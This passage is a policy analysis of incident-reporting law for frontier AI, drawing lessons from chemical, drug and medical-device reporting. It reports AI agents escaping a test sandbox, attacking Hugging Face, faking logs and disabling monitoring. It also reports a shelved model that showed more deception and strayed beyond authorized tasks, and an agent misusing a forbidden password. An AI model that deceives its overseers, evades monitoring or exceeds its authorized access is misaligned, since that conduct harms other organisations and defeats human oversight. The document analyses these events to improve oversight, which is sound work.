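Bonta could act on the breach whether or not it was reportable. He announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). On 16 November he sued in San Francisco Superior Court. The complaint's title page cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute, not SB 53.

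Bonta's two main claims are that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict controls and constant oversight while it tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and that its practices are a nuisance because they endanger the public. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he says, OpenAI knowingly tested the models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also alleges that the company missed or ignored signs that agents were escaping, and that it obstructed his investigation by answering subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

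Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. He also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the total would be $200,000 per defendant, less than the maximum penalty for a single unreported incident under SB 53. A count based on the number of people OpenAI misled could be much higher.

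OpenAI replied that Bonta seemed to be singling it out over a problem that "every major AI lab" had found. It cited its technical report, the independent investigation, stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying and disclosing misaligned behaviour, and said it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. The first point has some merit because Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed break-ins, but it does not address the claim that OpenAI misdescribed its own controls. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a private suit, targets Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same competition law. Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, opened an investigation under the state's consumer protection law, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging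 Face Breach* (2026).

Consumer protection law covers events that a narrow reporting rule misses, and it produced a figure that OpenAI had not stated publicly. But it works slowly: Bonta filed suit four months after the attack, and he alleges that he still lacks a full list of incidents. The case also gives developers a reason to be cautious about volunteering information, because Bonta uses OpenAI's own disclosures about disabled monitoring as evidence against it. Under a clear duty to report, a company would have to disclose such facts anyway.

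### Narrowness and vagueness in the result

If the legislature had deleted the injury requirement from SB 53's loss-of-control category and changed nothing else, OpenAI would have had to report the breach by 4 August. The law would still not define "loss of control", but any sensible definition would include hundreds of agents leaving a sandbox and attacking another company for a weekend without their developer noticing.

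If the legislature had instead kept the injury requirement and precisely defined deception, evaluation and increased risk, OpenAI's duty to report would have depended on the faked logs. Even with those definitions, OpenAI would have had no duty to report the same damage if the agents had done it openly.

California's gap therefore came mostly from the narrowness of its definition. Three of its four categories require injury or mass harm, which excluded the breach, and the fourth concerns deception, which was not the main reason the attack was dangerous. The same requirement excluded the German website and, as far as their public descriptions show, the break-ins by Anthropic's and Meta's models. Vagueness mattered less, but it left the deception category open to argument, so the state could decide that the category didn't apply and outsiders couldn't check why.

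Vagueness mattered more in the EU. OpenAI told the AI Office about the attack, but whether it had to depends on a non-binding interpretation by the Commission and on how broadly the exclusion for unreleased models applies.

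## When test results and other internal findings must be reported

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face on a particular weekend and left traces in another company's logs, but a safety finding often has no clear date and leaves no evidence outside the developer. A developer may run thousands of tests on a model before releasing it, and someone has to judge which results mean that the model is dangerous.

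Suppose the agent in the invented password test used the forbidden password in 3 of 200 runs. That is a rate of 1.5%, but with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 4.3%. If it is 1.5%, a developer that repeated the test would have about a 5% chance of seeing no misuse at all. Requiring developers to report every statistically significant result would produce many false alarms. A developer that makes 5,000 comparisons at the usual 5% significance level should expect around 250 even if nothing is wrong. Results also depend on which tools the testers give the model and how hard they push it. And because developers keep retraining their models, a worrying result may concern a version they have already replaced.

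Section 8(e) of the US Toxic Substances Control Act, which took effect in 1977, is the closest older rule to a duty to report AI test results. It covers what a chemical company learns about a product, whether or not the product has hurt anyone.

### What chemical companies must report

Section 8(e) applies to anyone who makes, imports, processes or distributes a chemical. If they obtain information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical presents a substantial risk of injury to health or the environment, they must immediately inform the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), unless they know the agency has already been adequately informed. The EPA Alumni Association's *Toxic Substances* traces the duty to a concern that manufacturers had been slow to disclose dangers, such as the evidence that vinyl chloride caused a rare liver cancer in workers.

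The wording leaves a lot to judgment, so the agency published guidance in 1978 and reissued it with changes in EPA (2003). A substantial risk is one "of considerable concern" because of how serious the effect is and how likely it is to occur. The more serious the effect, the less the likelihood matters. For cancer, birth defects and other grave effects, the chemical's presence on the market is enough evidence that people are exposed to it. Companies may not weigh the risk against the chemical's economic benefits.

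A company should not wait for conclusive proof before reporting. Preliminary results from an unfinished study can be reportable, but the evidence must reliably tie the effect to the chemical. The company "obtains" information when any officer or employee capable of appreciating its significance does. It must then report "immediately", which EPA now interprets as within 30 calendar days. Until 2003 the limit was 15 working days.

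EPA's *Toxic Substances Control Act Section 8(e)*, a set of questions and answers, adds numerical cut-offs for some common tests. One test measures the dose that kills half of the test animals. If that dose, when swallowed, is below 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, the result is reportable regardless of exposure. Between 50 and 500 milligrams, the company should consider the amount of exposure, and above 500 the result is not reportable. These cut-offs make a vague statute much easier to apply. However, they depend on a standard test whose results mean roughly the same thing in every laboratory, and AI developers have no such test for deception or loss of control.

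Companies need not report published findings or results that only confirm a well-established effect. They also have no duty to search for information. This could tempt a company to look less closely, but EPA warns that negligence or deliberate avoidance is no excuse.

The guidance also covers employees who notice a danger when their managers disagree. Employees capable of recognising reportable information have their own duty to report it. A company can take over that duty by setting up an internal reporting procedure, but it must tell the employee in writing whether it sent the report to the agency and, if it did not, that the employee may do so directly. When a company decides not to report, an employee who may disagree therefore has a written record of that decision. The three state AI laws do not expressly require such a record.

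### The 1991 audit programme

By 1991 EPA suspected that companies had still not reported many studies that they should have. EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991) describes enforcement cases in which companies had found serious health effects and then wrongly discounted them by weighing each study against other evidence about the chemical. In EPA's view, a company should consider reporting a significant increase in tumours in an animal study without first weighing it against other evidence. Some companies replied that EPA had changed its interpretation, and that very high penalties discouraged them from auditing old studies. EPA denied any change but offered the companies an audit agreement.

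Companies that registered by 2 May 1991 would search their files and submit anything reportable. They would pay $15,000 for each late study of effects in humans and $6,000 for any other late study, up to $1 million in total, and would face no further penalty for reporting those studies late. If a company left out a study it considered not reportable, the agency could still seek full penalties for it. In April, EPA (1991) softened the terms by letting companies settle without admitting or denying a violation and by allowing extensions for those with many records to review.

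EPA later counted 20,070 initial reports under section 8(e) between January 1977 and November 2015, and attributed about 10,500 of them to the audit programme. The other 9,570 averaged about 245 a year, so the programme brought in as many reports as more than 40 years of ordinary reporting at that rate.

Companies may not have been legally required to submit some of the 10,500. A company reached the $1 million cap with its 167th animal study. After that, submitting another study cost nothing and protected the company from a much larger penalty, so a sensible lawyer would have advised submitting every doubtful file. Still, overcaution alone probably doesn't explain so large a total, and the agency later saw a similar effect on a smaller scale. After a case over an unreported new chemical, the computer maker Hewlett-Packard agreed to audit its other facilities with its liability capped at $600,000.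 It submitted nine section 8(e) reports, each of which would have led to a million-dollar enforcement action without the cap, according to EPA's *TSCA Enforcement Environmental Results*.

The audit went less well where the guidance was unclear. Companies asked what counted as "widespread and previously unsuspected" contamination of the environment, and in June 1991 the agency suspended that part of its guidance because it needed clarification. The agency planned to write a replacement and then collect contamination data in a second phase of the audit. When it proposed new guidance in 1993, 49 companies and industry associations commented, and commenters asked for as many "bright lines" as possible. The agency concluded that any final text would differ too much from the old one to apply to past conduct, so it dropped the second phase and ended the programme in 1996. It did not publish the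 replacement guidance until 2003.

### DuPont and PFOA

DuPont used PFOA, a synthetic chemical, to make Teflon products at a plant in West Virginia starting in 1951. In 1981 it obtained blood data from pregnant workers and their babies, which showed that the chemical crosses the placenta in humans. The Environmental Protection Agency learned of these data in March 2001 from Robert Bilott, a lawyer who had obtained DuPont's documents in a lawsuit over contaminated drinking water. The documents also indicated that DuPont had known since 1987 that tap water near the plant exceeded its own limit for PFOA.

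DuPont took part in the audit programme and settled under it in October 1996, but kept the placental data in its files. An audit that relies on a company's own judgment of what is reportable can miss the studies that the company misjudged or preferred not to disclose.

The agency eventually alleged eight violations, seven of them under section 8(e). DuPont settled in December 2005 for a $10.25 million penalty and $6.25 million of environmental projects, which EPA (2005) called the largest civil administrative penalty it had ever obtained under any environmental statute. The theoretical maximum was far higher. Nakayama (2005), in *Consent Agreement and Proposed Final Order*, a memorandum from the agency's head of enforcement to its appeals board, calculated the maximum for the placental data alone by adding up a daily fine for almost 20 years:

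5,709 days × $25,000 + 1,495 days × $27,500 = $183,837,500

The $10.25 million penalty was less than 6% of that. Nakayama attributed the gap to the risk of losing in court. DuPont was ready to argue that it had already submitted similar data from animals, so the human data only confirmed a known effect and did not conclusively show a substantial risk. If a judge had found that the missing data did not directly disrupt the agency's work, the agency's penalty policy would have reduced the maximum for that violation to about $6.1 million. A five-year limit on penalties could also have excluded most of the violation period.

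The drinking water charge was weaker, partly because the agency's notices, letters and amendments during the audit programme had left it somewhat unclear what companies had to report in those years. The judge wrote that she was having "great difficulty making sense of" one of the documents. Nakayama accepted that the agency might recover nothing on this charge.

### Vague wording or weak enforcement

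The audit programme suggests that companies could recognise many reportable studies without a clearer statute. The agency set low penalties for late reporting and threatened companies that stayed silent, and companies submitted thousands of studies. But the agency also gave participants guidance and examples, so it is unclear how much of the response came from better explanation and how much from the penalties.

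The vagueness of "substantial risk" is a poor explanation for DuPont's 20 years of silence about the placental data. In 1997 the agency used its powers under DuPont's hazardous waste permit to request "known toxicological information" about PFOA, and DuPont left the 1981 data out of its reply. That request did not depend on what counts as a substantial risk, and Nakayama thought it clearly covered the data. Enforcement had also been weak. Before 2005, the largest settlements under section 8(e) were the capped $1 million payments from the audit, and the agency had never persuaded an administrative judge to impose the daily maximum. It learned of the data only because private litigation exposed them.

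Unclear guidance also hampered the agency's attempt to punish DuPont, because it gave the company defences and let it settle for less. That weakens the threat to the next company. According to Nakayama, section 8(e) reports and other useful submissions rose significantly after the agency filed its first complaint in July 2004. As head of enforcement, he had an interest in crediting the complaint, and the revised guidance issued only a year earlier may have contributed to the rise, but his conclusion fits what happened in 1991.

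A regulator with broad reporting rules also needs people to read the reports. According to *EPA Announces Clearance of Backlog of Chemical Risk Notifications* (Bergeson and Hutton, 2025), the agency announced in October 2025 that it had cleared an "extensive backlog" of section 8(e) notices awaiting review. EPA also has to keep its guidance current. In its *Response to Comment for TSCA Section 8(e) Information Collection Request (ICR) Renewal*, it promises to update its 2003 text to cover newer test methods that do not use animals. AI test methods change much faster than those in toxicology, so numerical cut-offs written into a statute would soon be obsolete.

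### Attempts to collect AI test results

The US government briefly imposed a duty of this kind on AI developers. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to require developers of the most powerful models to share the results of red-team tests. Until NIST had written guidance on such testing, the requirement covered results on listed subjects, including help with biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, and self-replication. Developers had to share these results whether or not they found them alarming, which avoided much of the problem of interpretation. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule for collecting the information every quarter. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department finalized the rule.

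Researchers made broader proposals in 2024. Kolt and colleagues wanted developers to report safety-critical information to government, industry and civil society, so that each could respond to risks it would otherwise miss. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), by O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, proposed that developers and others send evidence of capabilities with both legitimate and dangerous uses to a central coordinator, which would pass the important reports to agencies and companies able to prepare defences. Unlike many incident reports, a capability report can arrive before any harm occurs, giving a power company, for example, time to fix its software before a model attacks it.

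The state laws that followed adopted little of the 2024 proposals and let developers report most findings only in summaries. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a federal bill introduced on 25 June 2026 by Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas, is closer to those proposals. According to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026), it would require developers to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days of discovery. The department would pass the most serious incidents to congressional leaders within 48 hours.

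Moran's bill would have the department decide which models to cover and set the reporting thresholds after consulting developers and other experts. This is reasonable because the tests change quickly, and the resulting thresholds could be firmer than the EPA's non-binding guidance. But the bill's effect would depend on where the department set them. Developers sell models partly for their ability to find software flaws, so a low threshold for hacking ability would cover every new frontier model, while a high one might cover none until after an attack.

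### California's summaries and OpenAI's missing risk tiers

SB 53 already requires large frontier developers to regularly send the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use of their models. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* gives the schedule as every three months or another reasonable interval that the developer chooses and communicates to the office in writing.

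This duty covers models that outsiders cannot see and does not depend on an injury, but it is otherwise much weaker than section 8(e). The developer decides what to assess, and the state receives a summary of the conclusion, which need not include the tests behind it. If the company concludes that a worrying result has little to do with mass harm, the result may never appear in the summary. A result obtained the day after one summary can also wait three months for the next, and OpenAI made major releases in June, July and September 2026.

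For models that a large developer releases, SB 53 relies on public documents. The developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk at each release. A dispute over OpenAI's framework shows how this can fail. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times that year. OpenAI's framework, published in May, commits it to assessing each new model for four kinds of risk, including loss of control, and giving each a tier from one to three. Its public documents for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contained no tiers.

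OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It had published assessments under a separate document, its Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. But the Midas Project points out that the framework does not assess loss of control, the danger that the Hugging Face breach had just brought to attention.

OpenAI may have assigned the tiers without publishing them, but that is only a partial defence. If the company assessed the risk of catastrophe from loss of control, SB 53 appears to require it to publish a summary of the assessment. If it made no such assessment, it seems to have departed from its own framework. The state can investigate either possibility without defining a dangerous test result, by comparing what OpenAI promised with what it did. The drawback is that OpenAI wrote the promise itself. Tyler Johnston, who founded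 the Midas Project, told Forlini that it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are".

### The shelved model

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) quotes the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the model showed more deception and had trouble staying within authorized tasks.

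On these facts, no current rule clearly required OpenAI to report the results. They were not a critical safety incident under California's SB 53, because nobody was hurt and the law excludes deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI could have had to report if the model had also deceived it during ordinary work in a way that showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. New York's and Illinois' laws, which share California's definition, were not yet in force.

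California's requirement for summaries on internal use comes closest to covering this test result. If OpenAI's staff were using the model and the company assessed whether that use could cause a catastrophe, it would have to send the state a summary of the assessment. A high rate of deception would be evidence for such an assessment, but the test alone would not count as one. SB 53 also requires public summaries, but these are due when a company releases a model, so OpenAI's cautious decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra also avoided a duty to publish what it had found.

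The EU rules leave a similar gap. The results caused none of the harms in the definition of a serious incident, and the Code of Practice ties its main safety report on a model to placing that model on the market. Under the US guidance of October 2026, a test run in which the model exceeded its authorized task might count as a control incident, because the definition includes actions during evaluations. But the guidance is voluntary and appeared after OpenAI made its decision. If passed, Moran's bill might cover the results, but deception is a tendency and may not count as a "capability".

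A law that copied section 8(e) would probably have led to a report. OpenAI could argue that its standards are deliberately strict, so a model can miss them without posing a substantial risk to anyone. It could also argue that an unreleased model exposes nobody. The EPA rejected the second argument for chemicals in 1991, when it told companies that believing nobody was exposed to a research-stage substance was no reason to discount its serious toxic effects. The argument is even weaker for AI, since the models that attacked Hugging Face were being tested at the time.

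### Three possible triggers

A legislature that wanted such results reported could base the reporting duty on something the developer has already written or decided, rather than on whether a model is dangerous in the abstract.

| Trigger | What a regulator could check | Would it cover GPT-6.1 Astra? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A result crosses a threshold in the developer's own framework | The framework and the test result | Only if the framework sets a threshold for the behaviour | Developers choose their own thresholds |
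| A result contradicts a claim the developer has published | The claim and the later result | Probably not, as the model was unreleased | Vague claims are hard to contradict |
| A result changes a release decision | Meeting records, release plans and internal messages | Yes | It misses a model released despite bad results |

Crossing a framework threshold is the easiest of these triggers to date and verify. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "critical" for cyber risk, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework, meaning that the model can carry out advanced cyberattacks autonomously. OpenAI published that rating, but a reporting duty could have required it to tell the government as soon as it reached the rating, when there might still have been time to warn likely targets. Anthropic made a similar but voluntary commitment in 2025, when it promised to notify the government if a model needed stronger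 safeguards. However, companies would have a reason to set thresholds high or leave risks out of their frameworks, and a regulator could not compare one company's "critical" with another's. Because OpenAI has two frameworks, there would also be disputes about which one counts. SB 53 limits quiet changes by requiring large developers to publish and explain any material modification to their frameworks.

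The second trigger would work best after release. Suppose a developer reports that its model deceived testers in 1% of runs, and a later test under the same conditions finds 6%. The developer would only have to decide whether customers and officials are relying on a figure it now knows to be wrong, not whether 6% is dangerous. Similarly, the EPA says companies should consider reporting a routine toxicity test if it shows harm at a lower dose than earlier reports did. The rule would need to allow for chance, because 3 deceptive runs in 200 would not contradict an earlier result of 2 in 200. It would also give developers a reason to publish fewer exact figures, so it would have to come with a duty to publish some.

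A reporting rule triggered by release decisions would cover GPT-6.1 Astra without defining deception or alignment. OpenAI could hardly argue that the results were too uncertain to report when they were strong enough to hold back a product. A delay can have several causes, and a company might blame a busy schedule instead of a failed safety test, but the decision-makers' messages would usually show whether the test mattered.

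The objection is that this trigger burdens careful developers, because a company that finds a problem and holds its model back must report, while a company that finds the same problem and releases anyway does not have to. A legislature could correct this by also requiring a report whenever a developer releases a model that failed one of its own release tests, or changes the test so that the model passes. The developer would then have to report the failed test whether or not it released the model.

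## Suspicion and unexpectedness in drug and device reporting

US drug regulation already uses a company's own documents to help decide what is reportable. Under section 312.32 of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulations, a company that sponsors a trial of an experimental drug must send an urgent report when a patient suffers a serious reaction that the drug may have caused and that the drug's safety documents did not describe. The current text is in the government's online code, eCFR, under *IND safety reporting* (an IND is an investigational new drug application).

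The test starts from an adverse event, which is any medical harm that follows use of a drug, whether or not the drug caused it. People in trials are often ill already, and many get worse for reasons unrelated to the drug. The three conditions identify the events the FDA needs to hear about quickly.

### Serious, unexpected and suspected

An event is serious if the sponsor or the trial doctor judges that it led to death, an immediate risk of death, a hospital stay, lasting incapacity or a birth defect. Other events can count as serious if they need treatment to prevent one of these outcomes. Seriousness depends on what actually happened, so a reaction is not life-threatening just because a more severe form would have been fatal. The definition therefore leaves out many near misses.

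An event is unexpected if the investigator's brochure, which tells trial doctors what the sponsor knows about the drug's risks, does not list it or lists only something milder or more general. If the brochure mentions only hepatitis or raised liver enzymes, the death of liver tissue is unexpected because it is more severe. If it lists only strokes, inflammation of the brain's blood vessels is unexpected because it is more specific. An event is also unexpected if the brochure links it to a class of drugs but not to the particular drug.

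An event is suspected if there is a "reasonable possibility" that the drug caused it, which means that some evidence suggests a causal relationship. The rule gives three examples of such evidence, and they depend on how often the event happens anyway:

- a single case of something rare that doctors strongly associate with drugs, such as liver injury or Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a severe skin reaction;
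- one or more cases of something that drugs do not usually cause but that is rare among the people taking this one, such as a torn tendon;
- for events that are common among such patients, an analysis showing that they happen more often in the treated group than in a control group.

The sponsor has 15 calendar days to report after determining that the event qualifies. If the reaction was fatal or life-threatening, the sponsor has seven days from when it first received the information. The shorter deadline is also harder to postpone, because it doesn't depend on when the sponsor decides that the event qualifies.

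Suppose a trial doctor tells a sponsor on 3 June that a patient taking a new arthritis drug is in hospital because part of the liver has died. The hospital stay makes the event serious. The brochure mentions only raised liver enzymes, so the event is unexpected. The rule lists liver injury among the events for which a single case is enough to suspect the drug, so the event also counts as suspected. If the patient was at immediate risk of death, the report is due by 10 June. If not, and the sponsor determines on 12 June that the case qualifies, the report is due by 27 June.

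If the patients in the same trial were elderly, a single heart attack would not be reportable without other evidence pointing to the drug. A heart attack is serious, and the brochure may not mention it, but some elderly people have heart attacks whatever they take. If 15 of 500 patients on the drug had heart attacks and only 4 of 500 on a placebo did, the sponsor would have to report the pattern, since chance alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in 50.

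The rule also requires a sponsor to report findings from animal or laboratory tests that suggest a significant risk to people, and any clinically important rise in the rate of a serious suspected reaction above the rate listed in the brochure or the trial's protocol. Under the regulation, a significant finding would ordinarily lead to a safety-related change in the protocol, the consent form or the brochure. This resembles a reporting trigger based on release decisions, because in both cases the company's own response is evidence that the finding mattered.

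### The flood of uninformative reports

The FDA published this version of the rule in September 2010, and it took effect in March 2011. According to the *Safety Reporting Meeting Summary* (2021) from CTTI, a body that works to improve clinical trials, the rule clarified that sponsors should not send urgent reports of individual cases when there is little reason to believe the drug was responsible. *New FDA Regulation to Improve Safety Reporting in Clinical Trials* (2011), an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, explained that single cases nobody can interpret may distract the FDA, trial doctors and ethics boards from real safety problems. Sponsors must send each report to the FDA and every participating investigator, so a useless report in a trial with 200 investigators takes up the time of all 200.

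The new rule was meant to reduce unnecessary reports, but it seems to have had little effect on cancer trials. The FDA's cancer office received an average of 17,686 urgent reports a year from 2006 to 2014, and the number per drug application appeared to rise slightly after the rule. Jonathan Jarow, Sean Khozin and colleagues at the FDA audited a random sample of 160 urgent reports that the office received in 2015. Only 22, or 14%, were informative, according to the study's abstract, which Institut National du Cancer (2016) reproduced. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, describes the other 86% as uninformative or outside the FDA's criteria.

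With a sample of 160, the true share of informative reports could plausibly be between 9% and 20%, which is still low. But in cancer trials it is hard to tell whether a drug caused a serious event, because the patients are very ill and the disease itself causes many such events. The share might be higher for drugs that healthier people take. The abstract does not explain why sponsors kept sending uninformative reports, but companies probably worry less about sending an unnecessary report than about missing a necessary one.

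Part of the answer may be to filter reports at the right level. WCG, a clinical trial services company, summarises two guidance documents that the FDA issued in December 2025. Under this guidance, trial doctors must immediately tell the sponsor about all serious adverse events, even those they don't think the drug caused, and give their view on causation. The sponsor then decides what goes to the FDA. This makes sense because in a trial of 1,000 patients, one doctor may see a single heart attack, while the sponsor can compare all the patients.

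### Device malfunctions that hurt nobody

The FDA's reporting rule for medical devices applies whether or not an event was unexpected. Section 803.50, in eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*, gives a manufacturer 30 calendar days to report after it learns of information that "reasonably suggests" one of two things. Either a device may have played a part in someone's death or serious injury, or it malfunctioned in a way that would be likely to lead to such harm if the same thing happened again.

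The second ground, malfunction, is a binding legal trigger that requires no injury. A malfunction is a failure to meet the device's specifications, which include every claim on the label, or to perform as intended. FDA's guidance on the rule, *Medical Device Reporting for Manufacturers* (2016), says companies must presume that a malfunction will recur rather than estimate how likely that is. The malfunction is reportable if the chance of death or serious injury from a recurrence is "not remote". Such a malfunction is reportable even if routine maintenance would fix the fault.

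Once a malfunction has killed or seriously injured someone, the FDA presumes that it could do so again. The manufacturer must then report further cases, even harmless ones. Under the guidance, this presumption can end after two years without another death or serious injury from the same malfunction, or when valid data show that the likelihood of one is remote.

| Part of the trigger | Experimental drugs | Medical devices |
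|---|---|---|
| Kind of thing reported | Reactions, rises in their rate, and findings from studies and laboratory tests | Deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions |
| Severity | Death, a hospital stay or similar harm, for a single reaction | Death or serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause one if it recurs |
| Causal link | Evidence suggests that the drug caused the event | The device may have caused or contributed to it |
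| Must the event be unexpected? | Yes, for a single reaction | No |
| Deadline | 15 days from determination, or 7 from receipt if fatal or life-threatening | 30 days from awareness, or 5 working days if urgent action is needed to protect public health |

The FDA requires device manufacturers to report an injury even if the label warned of exactly that injury. They must also report injuries caused by a user's mistake, because such mistakes often result from confusing labels or poor design.

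A manufacturer does not have to report a harm if a qualified person, such as a doctor, nurse or biomedical engineer, could reasonably conclude that the device did not contribute to it. According to FindLaw, a legal reference site, the company must then keep the information that this person relied on. Under FDA guidance, the file should also name the person who made the decision and document the reasoning, and FDA staff may inspect and copy it.

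### Late and missing reports

Many device reports from manufacturers arrive late. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* summarises a 2025 study in *The BMJ* of about 4.43 million manufacturer reports that the FDA received between September 2019 and December 2022. The researchers compared the date each manufacturer said it had learned of the event with the date the FDA received the report.

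| When the FDA received the report | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within 30 days | 3,146,957 | 71% |
| After 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| After more than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Unknown, because a date was missing or invalid | 685,094 | 15.5% |

The press release says that over 1.2 million reports missed the deadline, but that figure includes the reports without usable dates. Healthcare Purchasing News' *About One Third of Medical Device Adverse Events Were Submitted Past Regulatory* (2025) quotes the more careful wording that manufacturers had "not demonstrably submitted" nearly a third of reports on time. About 600,000 reports, or 13.5%, were definitely late, including 1,004 reports of deaths.

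Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of the late reports. All manufacturers work under the same definition, so its wording is unlikely to be the main reason late reports were so concentrated. Still, a company could have spent months deciding whether an ambiguous complaint "reasonably suggested" a reportable event, and the researchers could not determine why reports were late. They suggested that more active FDA enforcement might deter late reporting, according to MedTech Dive, a trade publication.

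Almost two-thirds of the 4.43 million reports concerned malfunctions rather than injuries or deaths. A trigger that requires no injury can therefore produce most of a regulator's reports, in this case about 2,350 a day. AI developers' worry about the volume of reports is realistic, but the FDA has kept the trigger and lets manufacturers of some devices group certain malfunctions in periodic summaries.

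The *BMJ* study could examine only the reports that reached the FDA, so it does not show how many events went unreported. Most evidence on missing reports concerns health workers. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* combined surveys of several thousand health workers about harm from medical devices. About 45% had encountered such harm and about 17% had ever reported it, though results varied greatly between surveys. *Evaluating the impact of the EU Medical Device Regulation (MDR) on mortality* cites an estimate that Australian authorities receive official reports of only about 0.5% of adverse device events, and notes that people report deaths more often than other events.

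These figures are weak evidence of whether companies obey a duty to report. In the United States, reporting device problems is optional for individual health professionals, who may not have time or may not realise that a device was at fault. The closest equivalent in AI is a customer who notices a model misbehaving and doesn't report it. Developers depend on customers to report problems as much as pacemaker manufacturers depend on doctors.

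### AI-enabled medical devices

The device rule already applies to AI products such as software that reads scans. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) linked 823 AI-enabled devices to 943 reports that the FDA received from 2010 to 2023. About 91% of the reports described malfunctions, compared with 77% for other devices. One blood glucose monitor accounted for 275 of them.

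Some of the most useful reports came from the malfunction trigger. Two concerned a hospital monitoring platform that failed to send emergency alerts to the right people. Another such failure could have seriously harmed a patient, but because these two did not, a rule limited to injuries would have missed them.

Other reports were hard to interpret. The database contained only two deaths, and nothing in either report linked the death to the device. In another case, software that assesses blood flow to the heart produced a negative result for a patient who later developed severe chest pain and needed urgent treatment. The company reported an injury, then found that one of its analysts had made the mistake and that the software had worked. Babic and colleagues treat this as overreporting. That is fair if the aim is to count AI failures, but reporting under the FDA's rule depends on whether the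 device as a whole may have contributed to the injury, so the company was right to report it.

Their more important criticism is that some failures of AI systems are visible only across many patients. Suppose software gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease, and 30 of them have it. The software is badly wrong, but no single result shows this, because a patient with an 80% chance of disease may be healthy, so nobody may ever file a report. A gradual decline in accuracy as a hospital's patients change may also go unreported, as may a tool's very different results for similar patients. Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers send quarterly updates on changes in training data, conditions of use and performance. The drug rule already partly addresses the problem by making a comparison between groups reportable even when no single case would be.

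*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found adverse event reports for only 5.2% of the AI devices the FDA had cleared up to July 2023, a lower rate than for comparable devices without AI. The devices may be safer, or their errors may be harder to notice. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for the second explanation. Of the 903 AI devices in the study, manufacturers had recalled 43, and 22 of those had no matching report in the FDA's database and no safety notice in 18 European countries. Outsiders therefore had no visible warning from the reports for about half the recalls. This does not prove that the companies broke the law, because a manufacturer can find and fix a fault before it causes a reportable event, and the researchers may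 have missed reports filed under other product names.

Researchers also struggle to find the reports that exist. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Kale and colleagues, 2026) found that most regulators' databases do not mark which devices use AI. Even a complete set of reports would not give failure rates, because the FDA's database does not record how often people use each device. An AI incident database would have the same problem unless reports identified the model and version and developers separately disclosed how much people used each version.

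### What carries over to general-purpose AI

*Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* argues that monitoring of medical AI can borrow a lot from drug monitoring, despite the differences between AI and drugs. Some of these ideas also suit general-purpose models, but others depend on features that only drugs and devices have.

The drug rule's approach to causation is useful for AI developers. If an agent disables its own monitoring without instruction, one case should be enough to report, because the developer's logs should show what the agent did and no background rate in the human population could explain it. Harm to users is harder to attribute. Suppose 1 person in 10,000 has a first psychotic episode each year. A chatbot with 100 million users would then have about 10,000 users a year who suffer one, even if it was harmless. A single case would therefore prove little unless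 something specific in the conversation linked the episode to the chatbot. A developer would need to compare groups, such as users of an old and a new version, but there is no control group when everyone receives a model on the same day.

The presumption that a malfunction will recur suits AI even better than hardware, because every copy of a model has the same weights, while a broken wire may affect only one infusion pump. If an agent misuses a password in 3 of 200 test runs, a developer should expect about 150 cases in 10,000 similar tasks. It would also have helped OpenAI to ask what a recurrence could do in May 2026, when staff saw agents breaking the rules by accessing the internet, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

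"Malfunction" is harder to apply to a general-purpose model because no label lists the model's intended functions. An operator's instructions can fill the gap for a particular task, as in the password test, where the agent was told to use only its own account. The severity test would also need to change, because an unauthorized database login will rarely cause a death. For AI, the test would have to be whether a recurrence could seriously compromise other organisations' systems or human oversight.

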